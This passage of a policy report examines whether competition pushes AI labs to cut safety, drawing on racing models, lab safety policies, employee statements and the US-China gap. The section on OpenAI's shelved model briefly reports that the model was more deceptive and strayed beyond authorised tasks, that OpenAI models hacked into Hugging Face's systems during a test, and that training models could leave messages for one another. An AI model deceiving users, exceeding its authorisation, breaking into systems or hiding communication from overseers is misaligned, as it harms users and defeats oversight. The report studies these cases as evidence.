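| Number of labs | Smallest V that justifies another month | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that each lab's models become a smaller part of the total danger as more labs join. If each new lab instead adds as much danger as each existing one, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five labs.

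More firms also mean more danger in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, even though the firms share a fixed pool of resources instead of each bringing their own. Above the model's critical market size, firms race for a prize they expect to be worse than nothing. An invented example shows why a firm might do this. Suppose that whoever builds AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every firm 20 units worse off, and earns 10 units if there is no disaster. The winner's average result is −8, and every other firm's is −12. All of them would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would rather be the winner, because staying out gives it no protection from the disaster. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, gives essentially this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

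Making the disaster worse doesn't change the firm's choice. If the loss is 200 units instead of 20, the winner's average result is −116 and the others' is −120, so winning is still better by 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a larger potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. This contradicts the common hope that labs will hold back once the danger is large enough.

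The hope is more reasonable if one lab's restraint can lead others to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the example above, one firm's restraint doesn't prompt restraint by the others.

Not every model favours fewer firms. Polborn (2025) found that the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them *less* reckless. In some cases of Armstrong and colleagues' model, described earlier, five teams were also safer than two. The claim that mergers would make AI safer therefore depends on particular assumptions about how firms compete. The case is strongest for going from two firms to one, since a single firm has no rival to race, but a monopoly has its own drawbacks.

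Giving each firm more resources can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it always brings AGI sooner, but that its effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper computing power depended instead on how much harder it becomes to make AI safe as AI improves. A government would need to know both this and whether the market is above or below the critical size before it could predict the effect of a tax on chips.

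### Can labs hold back without a rule?

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival for cheating. Real labs can punish cheating, as can the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Those firms sometimes keep pace with safety research without any government rule.

The benefit of slowing down depends almost entirely on how the rival responds. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing if its rival never slowed down, so it races. If the rival also slows down once the two are level, the leader's slowdown begins a permanently safe period, and both firms gain.

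The longer secrecy lasts, the more it weakens this arrangement. Suppose safety research advances at half of a firm's top speed and internal models stay hidden for six months. A firm that cheats can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. In this model, a government might therefore get most of the benefit of a common rule by requiring labs to disclose their progress, without setting their speed.

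In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh looked at firms that can stop only once and learn of a rival's stop after a delay. The danger ends when both have stopped. If news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, even though both would stop if they could see each other clearly. A firm prefers stopping first to racing forever when the average delay is shorter than

(λ − α + β) ÷ (rα)

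Here λ is the rate at which disaster strikes, α and β measure the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits, as before, and r is how much the firm discounts the future. In their example these are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If they are yearly rates, the delay must be shorter than 15 years. The payoffs, in years of current profit, are:

| What happens | The firm's payoff |
|---|---|
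| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| It stops and its rival never notices | 0.7 |
| It stops and its rival notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Its rival has stopped and it notices after a year on average | 6.9 |
| Both stop at once | 10 |

News that a lab had closed its research programme would surely reach its rivals within 15 years, so slow news would not cause endless racing here. But each lab would rather stop second than first (6.9 versus 4.7), so both may keep racing for a while in the hope that the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, this extra racing lasts about as long as the news takes to arrive.

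A rule that stopped both firms on the same day would avoid the wait and give each of them 10. It would help even firms that already wanted to stop, which may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. His model gives a more optimistic result than Gan's for a lab that moves first. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

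### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

Labs also have to decide when to release a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. In the model, releasing a system reveals for certain whether it is safe, while testing may miss a danger. The first firm to release keeps more than half of the customers if its system turns out to be safe.

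The example below uses their rules. The two firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A firm serving the whole market earns 1 unit per period with a safe system and loses 5 units if an accident occurs. In the "big head start" column, the first firm to release its system keeps 80% of the market and testing finds every danger. In the "small head start" column, it keeps 51% and testing finds 80% of dangers.

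| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Big head start | Small head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | Test first | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Release now | Test first | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Test first | Release now | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Release now | Release now | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When releasing first gives a firm a big head start, each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release untested systems and earn 0.30 each, although they would have earned 0.40 each if both had tested. A rule requiring both firms to test before release would make them both richer.

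With a small head start, each firm earns more by waiting for its rival to find out whether this kind of system is safe. Both wait and earn 0.22, although they would have earned 0.30 by releasing at once. Here a rule requiring tests would not change what the firms do, and it would block the early release that serves them better. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given head start, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late as the danger grows. When the danger is great enough, they don't release early, which is also best for them jointly.

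"Too late" here means too late for the firms' joint profits. If an accident would do great harm to other people, waiting is usually better for society. A government could try to make firms account for that harm by holding them liable for it. In this model, a single firm makes the right choice for society if its liability equals D ÷ (1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is what customers gain for each unit of the firm's profit. If C is 3, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so the right liability is a quarter of the harm. If D is 20, that liability is 5, the amount in the example.

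Yet when releasing first brings a large advantage, two firms facing this liability still release too early. Liability makes each firm account for harm to the public, but it doesn't remove the gain from beating a rival. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary. They also find that fear of missing out alone can lead firms to release early, even when each would wait if it expected the other to wait.

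### Would sharing discoveries slow the race?

A government could also end the contest between labs by removing secrecy. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make its rivals' models more dangerous as well as its own, so the lab would have to weigh all of the danger its work created, not just a third of it.

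Gan presents this as an ideal case. Labs that delayed publication would still have a head start, labs could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published. The model also covers only the danger of AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It leaves out the risk that people might use published methods to do harm, which is the main objection to openness in practice.

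Other models give further reasons for doubt. Choi and colleagues found that firms are more likely to release too early when their systems are similar, and labs that shared every discovery would probably build similar systems. But sharing would also shrink the head start, which makes releasing too early less likely, so the net effect is unclear. The models also differ on whether labs are safer when they know how far their rivals have got. Even if they are, a lab can reveal its progress to an evaluator without publishing its methods.

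### What the models leave out

In all the models, every lab can gain from restraint that none would choose alone, at least when the danger is large and the reward for leading is substantial. The models are much less useful for designing that restraint. None of them includes the cost of enforcing a rule, or compliance costs that weigh more heavily on small labs than on large ones. None estimates its main inputs from the behaviour of real labs.

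They also assume that a common rule binds every lab, but a government can bind only the labs within its reach. Under Gan's formulas, if a rule covered two of the three labs and the third continued at full speed, the risk of catastrophe would be 39%, compared with 6% if the rule covered all three. The exempt lab would also have a 96% chance of winning the prize.

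## Do competing labs in fact cut safety?

Competition has probably led at least one frontier lab to weaken its safety promises, but there is little direct evidence that it has led a lab to drop a safeguard already in use. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and gave its rivals' behaviour as the main reason. OpenAI, facing much the same rivals, shelved a new model that had done badly in safety tests. Labs publish too little about their safety work for outsiders to tell which case is more typical.

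### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes how people behaved in a game much like the two-lab game above. The researchers paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company racing their partner's. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

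The winner of the race, but not the loser, might also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both are always safe | Average earnings if both are always unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
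|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Overall, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who liked risk in a separate gambling task showed no sign of choosing Unsafe more often.

The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weak. The researchers don't report how often players who were behind chose Unsafe, only a statistical model of all the choices. In that model, if both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those ahead tended instead to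 be more likely to choose it again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

A rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had done so. In the planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, each does best in this game by matching the other whenever the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%.

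The experiment is a poor guide to how companies behave. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round. That alone could explain why some players took chances when they were behind. A real lab, however, can still cause an accident after falling behind. The researchers also had no comparison group playing without a rival, so they could not show that competition made anyone less careful.

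Companies answer to boards, lawyers and customers, and have much more than £2 at stake, which may make them more careful than the players. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, while most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so a lab has less reason to avoid one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

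Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

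The new policy makes Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. The strictest promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
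| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation where the game-theory models predict the most pressure to cut safety. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises don't cover. Anthropic would therefore decide for itself whether to pause when pausing would hurt it most.

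Anthropic weakened its promises about the future, but not the safeguards it was already using. Williams and Freund point out that it still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. It no longer unilaterally promises security that could stop hackers working for a government from stealing its models, and instead recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

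It is also unclear how firmly the old promise bound Anthropic. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving people a different impression. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another called the change a broken promise that people had relied on when making career decisions.

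Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that it had become hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security for AI models was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

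Anthropic had also hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into binding rules, but US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It told Business Insider that its decision reflected both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The two reasons are linked, because a rule that applied to every lab would have removed much of the disadvantage of pausing.

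Concern for its reputation would have pushed Anthropic against the change. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost all mainstream coverage described it as a retreat from the company's core safety promise. Cheaper safeguards can't explain the change either, since they would have made the promise easier to keep. Anthropic said its existing safeguards had come at "reasonable costs" but that later ones might not. Its decision therefore resembles the two-lab game, in which a lab adopts inexpensive safeguards whatever its rival does, but adopts more expensive ones only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

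Competition was probably a real cause of Anthropic's policy change, though a company has reason to blame its rivals for such a decision because wanting more revenue sounds worse. Anthropic also cited unclear thresholds and impossible security standards, but if those were the only problems, it would have had to relax its promise to delay in every situation. Instead, it still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead or when its rivals are careful.

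### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

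The last condition limits how far a race to the bottom could go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it couldn't then cite OpenAI's change as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. But the clause still lets the least careful lab pull the others down almost to its own level.

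Competitive pressure is only one possible reason for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help. Even a lab that cared only about the public might then drop a strict filter because it also blocks some harmless requests. The clause itself does not show that OpenAI has cut any safety measures. Since it requires a public announcement, outsiders should be able to see when OpenAI uses it.

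### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned is the clearest evidence against the prediction that competing labs cut safety. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

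OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 was probably expensive. On the rough figures given earlier, a month's delay would cost a lab of Anthropic's size between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, or more if a rival could keep the customers it won for years. OpenAI limited the loss by releasing a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months after news of the decision.

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an AI system that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, so a lab that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The case would be stronger evidence of restraint if the model had been safe for its users but dangerous to other people.

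An accident had also given OpenAI reason to reconsider its risks. In the summer of 2026, its models hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered while investigating that models in training had been able to leave messages for one another for months. Mowshowitz wrote that the company was deliberately slowing development afterwards. The accident may have raised OpenAI's estimate of the danger, and it certainly meant that another public failure would be more damaging.

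Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after the accident, quoting their past promises to stop in dangerous circumstances and threatening action in the Senate if they did not stop. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if a model reached its "critical" level of danger, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. When it applied that label to an Astra model in the summer, it locked the model down and took extra precautions. But Mowshowitz reported that it had no interest in a long pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release the model soon.

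OpenAI's behaviour fits a modified version of the prediction, in which labs accept delays of weeks to fix a visible problem but resist open-ended ones. One shelved model is too little evidence to confirm this. The public also tends to hear about cancelled launches but not about tests shortened to meet a deadline, so the known cases may make labs look more careful than they are.

### What employees say about the pressure

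Many people inside the labs think AI development may become too fast to manage. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz, it called for preparations that would allow a later slowdown, not for an immediate pause. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a copy of the list saved by the user akrolsmir (2026).

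The signatories included people who help decide how fast the labs go, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Executives who race while asking for a way to slow down together are behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The policy commentator Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the companies closest to automating AI research feel trapped in that dilemma.

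Still, an executive risks little by signing a statement, and doing so may improve the company's reputation or its influence over future rules. A wish to slow down also isn't evidence that anyone has skipped a safety test. Ordinary employees may risk more by signing, which could be why nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger is now so great that continuing is irrational even for a lab acting alone. If one lab stopped, it would also be easier for others to stop. If Irving is right, labs that keep going are misjudging their own interests, and competition explains less of their behaviour than they think.

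An employee gives up more by resigning than by signing a statement, so a resignation is stronger evidence that the employee believes the criticism. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the July statement, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk.

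David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim about slowing down.

Robinson's job gave him a close view of OpenAI's safety work, so his criticism deserves weight. But rapid growth or poor management can damage a company's culture even without pressure from rivals. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more worried than those who stay. Their accounts are good evidence that some insiders consider the labs careless, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause.

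### The data that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a record, for each model, of how much testing a lab planned, how much it completed and when it learned of its rivals' launches. If a lab usually completes the 60 days of testing it plans, but only 35 when a rival is about to release a similar model, competition is the likely cause. The record should include planned testing because labs may test dangerous models for longer, which could hide the effect of competition in a simple average of completed testing.

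Spending figures would help, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of its research computing covers a single week, so it can't show a trend. Even a series of such figures could be misread, because safety work can grow while its share shrinks. If a lab's research computing grows from 100 units to 300 while safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, the computing it uses for safety doubles from 6 units to 12. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous its models have become.

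Spending can also fall because safeguards become cheaper, as Anthropic's filters did. To distinguish this from cuts to safety, labs would need to publish their spending and their results on the same safety tests over several years. If spending fell while results held steady, that would suggest the lab had become more efficient. If results also worsened, that would suggest it had cut back on safety.

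The timing of changes in labs' safety practices would help separate competition from the other explanations. If a lab became more careful just after an accident or just before a new law took effect, a changed estimate of risk or expected regulation would be the more likely reason. If several labs shortened their testing whenever their models were close in ability, and lengthened it when one pulled ahead, the pattern would be hard to explain without competition.

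Such records could reveal launch plans, so labs have reason to keep them private, but an outside evaluator could examine them and publish only the comparison. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Outsiders could then check whether it kept to that minimum when a rival was catching up.

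## Do safety rules favour large labs or foreign rivals?

Today's frontier AI laws probably give large labs little advantage over small ones, and they cost too little to let Chinese labs take the lead. Other rules could favour large labs or help Chinese ones. A law that required the same paperwork of every developer could ruin a start-up with compliance costs that large labs would hardly notice. Chinese labs could catch up if a law imposed a long delay on American labs alone. One rule will seldom have both effects, because a cost that large labs hardly notice is too small to slow them down.

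### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought that an industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out, and would often prefer this to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every new firm. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

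Economists now associate the article with regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate, though Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase in it. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the argument, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that even rules that make people safer can weaken competition, because large firms cope with them more easily. His examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many small banks to close. This version suits AI safety laws better because it doesn't require anyone to have written the rules to protect incumbents.

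A market leader can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose the leader earns $80 million a year, ten small firms earn $2 million each, and a new rule costs every firm the same amount. If the small firms close, the leader takes over all their business.

| Rule | What the small firms do | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay open | $80 million |
| Costs every firm $1 million | Stay open | $79 million |
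| Costs every firm $3 million | Close | $97 million |
| Costs $3 million, small firms exempt | Stay open | $77 million |

The leader does best under the more expensive rule, but only if the rule also applies to the small firms.

A leader can also gain without driving anyone out. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, considered a leader competing with many small firms. If their costs rise, they sell less and the market price goes up. The leader gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For this to happen, the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) must rise by more than the leader's average cost multiplied by

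1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

Here σ is the leader's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. If σ is 0.6, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the multiple is 2.25.

A rule requiring safety filters could meet that condition. Anthropic's newest filters add about 1% to its computation, while the first version added 23.7%. Suppose all labs had equal computing costs and then had to run filters. If rivals had only the older kind, their costs would rise about 24 times as much as Anthropic's. But Anthropic has published its newer method, so rivals could adopt it.

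### What companies lobby for

Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, tested whether large companies support stricter rules. They used the reports that US lobbyists must file by law, covering 1999 to 2020. According to an earlier draft (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024), they started with about 2.3 million reports and kept the 127,850 that dealt with at least one of 12 areas of regulation, such as the environment and labour, and came from companies whose accounts they could match.

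Many reports name a bill but don't show whether the company supports it. Others use the word "support" for a measure that would weaken regulation. The researchers therefore classified 3,086 reports by hand and used them to train a program to classify the rest. The better of the program's two versions correctly classified 86% of the reports held back for testing.

Macedoni and Weinberger found that a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The link was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed, as their theory predicts. Companies with heavy debts or equipment that is hard to reuse tended to oppose regulation. They also considered whether large companies lobby to shape the rules, advertise their quality or improve their reputation,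 but none of these motives explained the link.

This is fairly good evidence that larger companies support regulation more, but weaker evidence of why. The 12 areas include intellectual property and trade remedies (such as duties on underpriced imports), which can benefit a large company without hurting a smaller domestic one. The study is also weak evidence about start-ups, because the average company in the 2024 draft had sales of about $19 billion.

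The overall level of support is less certain than the difference between large and small companies. Among reports with a clear position, 79% of those classified by hand favoured stricter rules, compared with 97% of those classified by the program in the draft. Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, puts the figure at about two-thirds.

Large companies may also want stricter rules without getting them. The Mercatus Center's *Industry Size and Regulation* reports no statistically significant link between the number of restrictions US states place on an industry and either the average size of its firms or how concentrated it is.

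### Do AI laws protect the leaders?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the heads of Google and OpenAI had both asked for more regulation of AI. It warns that new rules could strengthen their companies' position because newcomers would find it harder to comply.

The laws that California and New York later passed mostly avoid this. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up with a $10 million budget pays almost nothing, so the effect is similar to the case in the last row of the table above, where the leader loses money but its small rivals don't.

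Such exemptions are consistent with Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than they would in an unregulated market. For example, when the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%.

The laws still favour the largest labs over the smallest ones they cover. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million and about 0.006% for one that earns $81 billion. But a 1% cost would rarely drive a company out of business, and the largest labs gain little unless it does.

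### Crossing the threshold

A developer takes on most of the state laws' duties at once when its revenue passes $500 million. If those duties cost $5 million a year, the company needs about $5.9 million in extra sales to cover them, at a gross margin of 85%. A company that expects its revenue to level off at $501 million therefore has a reason to keep it at $499 million.

Few AI developers are likely to be in that position. If a company's revenue grows steadily from $500 million to $1 billion over a year, staying below the threshold would save it $5 million but mean giving up $250 million in sales and about $210 million in gross margin.

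The EU's AI Act, which has no revenue threshold, could burden newcomers more as computing gets cheaper. On The Future Society's figures, compliance costs about 0.4% of the investment in a model at the EU's compute threshold. If that investment fell to a tenth of its current level, the same compliance work would cost about 4% of it. A legislature could prevent this by updating the compute threshold.

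### Developers who give their models away

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can meet many legal duties as easily as other labs can, such as publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and protecting the model from theft before release. But once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't withdraw their copies, monitor how they use it or make them keep its filters on.

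Open-weight developers therefore have to do more of their safety work before release. The Chinese company Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would wait about two weeks before releasing its GLM-5.3 model to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

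The extra caution is reasonable for a model this capable. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic can cut off a customer it learns is misusing Mythos, but Z.ai can't cut off someone running GLM-5.3 on their own computer.

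A law could rule out open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring every developer to monitor use after release or to be able to recall a dangerous model. Open-weight developers could comply only by keeping their models private, and closed labs would then lose some of their closest competitors. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Open-weight models are also often cheaper for customers to run.

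Such a law would not necessarily be regulatory capture. Released weights can't be recalled, so if a model can do serious harm, releasing its weights is more dangerous than offering it in a form the developer can withdraw. An equally strict safety standard will therefore cost open-weight developers more. If the model can't do serious harm, the same requirement would mainly protect closed labs from competition.

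### Would the lead pass to China?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, identifies three assumptions behind this argument: that a lead would last long enough to be worth having, that safety rules slow labs down substantially, and that winning the race without them would make a country safer. American labs slowed by a rule can also lose their lead only if their Chinese rivals are close behind and don't slow down too.

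Suppose American labs are seven months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. If Chinese labs keep their pace, the effect of a safety rule depends on how much it slows the Americans:

| Effect on American labs | Lead after one year | When the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Every release comes a month later, but research is unaffected | 6 months | Never |
| Research slows by 2% | 6.8 months | After 29 years |
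| Research slows by 10% | 5.8 months | After about 6 years |
| Research slows by 50% | 1 month | After 14 months |

Current laws probably don't slow research by even 2%. They cost a large lab less than 0.1% of its revenue, and California and New York let it release a model the same day it publishes its safety report. The argument about China is much stronger against something like the common rule in Gan's model, which would cut capability research almost to zero. If that rule bound only American labs, a seven-month lead would disappear in little more than seven months.

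Most estimates put Chinese labs between four and nine months behind:

- Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.
- David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).
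- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap might have grown from between three and six months to nine.

Test scores can make the gap between US and Chinese models look much smaller or larger. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, in The Straits Times, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, because DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. On another index in late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and the two tests measure different things. Estimates of the gap in months are easier to compare with the delay that a safety rule might cause.

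These comparisons also cover only models that the public or outside testers can use. Axios reports that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, matching some abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A delayed release can therefore make China look closer to the United States without slowing American research. The delay still matters commercially, because customers can't buy an unreleased model.

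### Do Chinese labs have costs of their own?

US export controls limit Chinese labs' access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it could get less computing power. For now, these limits may slow Chinese labs more than any existing safety law slows American ones.

Chinese companies also have rules to follow at home. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal would ban tools that generate malicious code and restrict those that find software flaws. In July, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that policy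 analysts had warned that China might tighten its approach to open-weight models.

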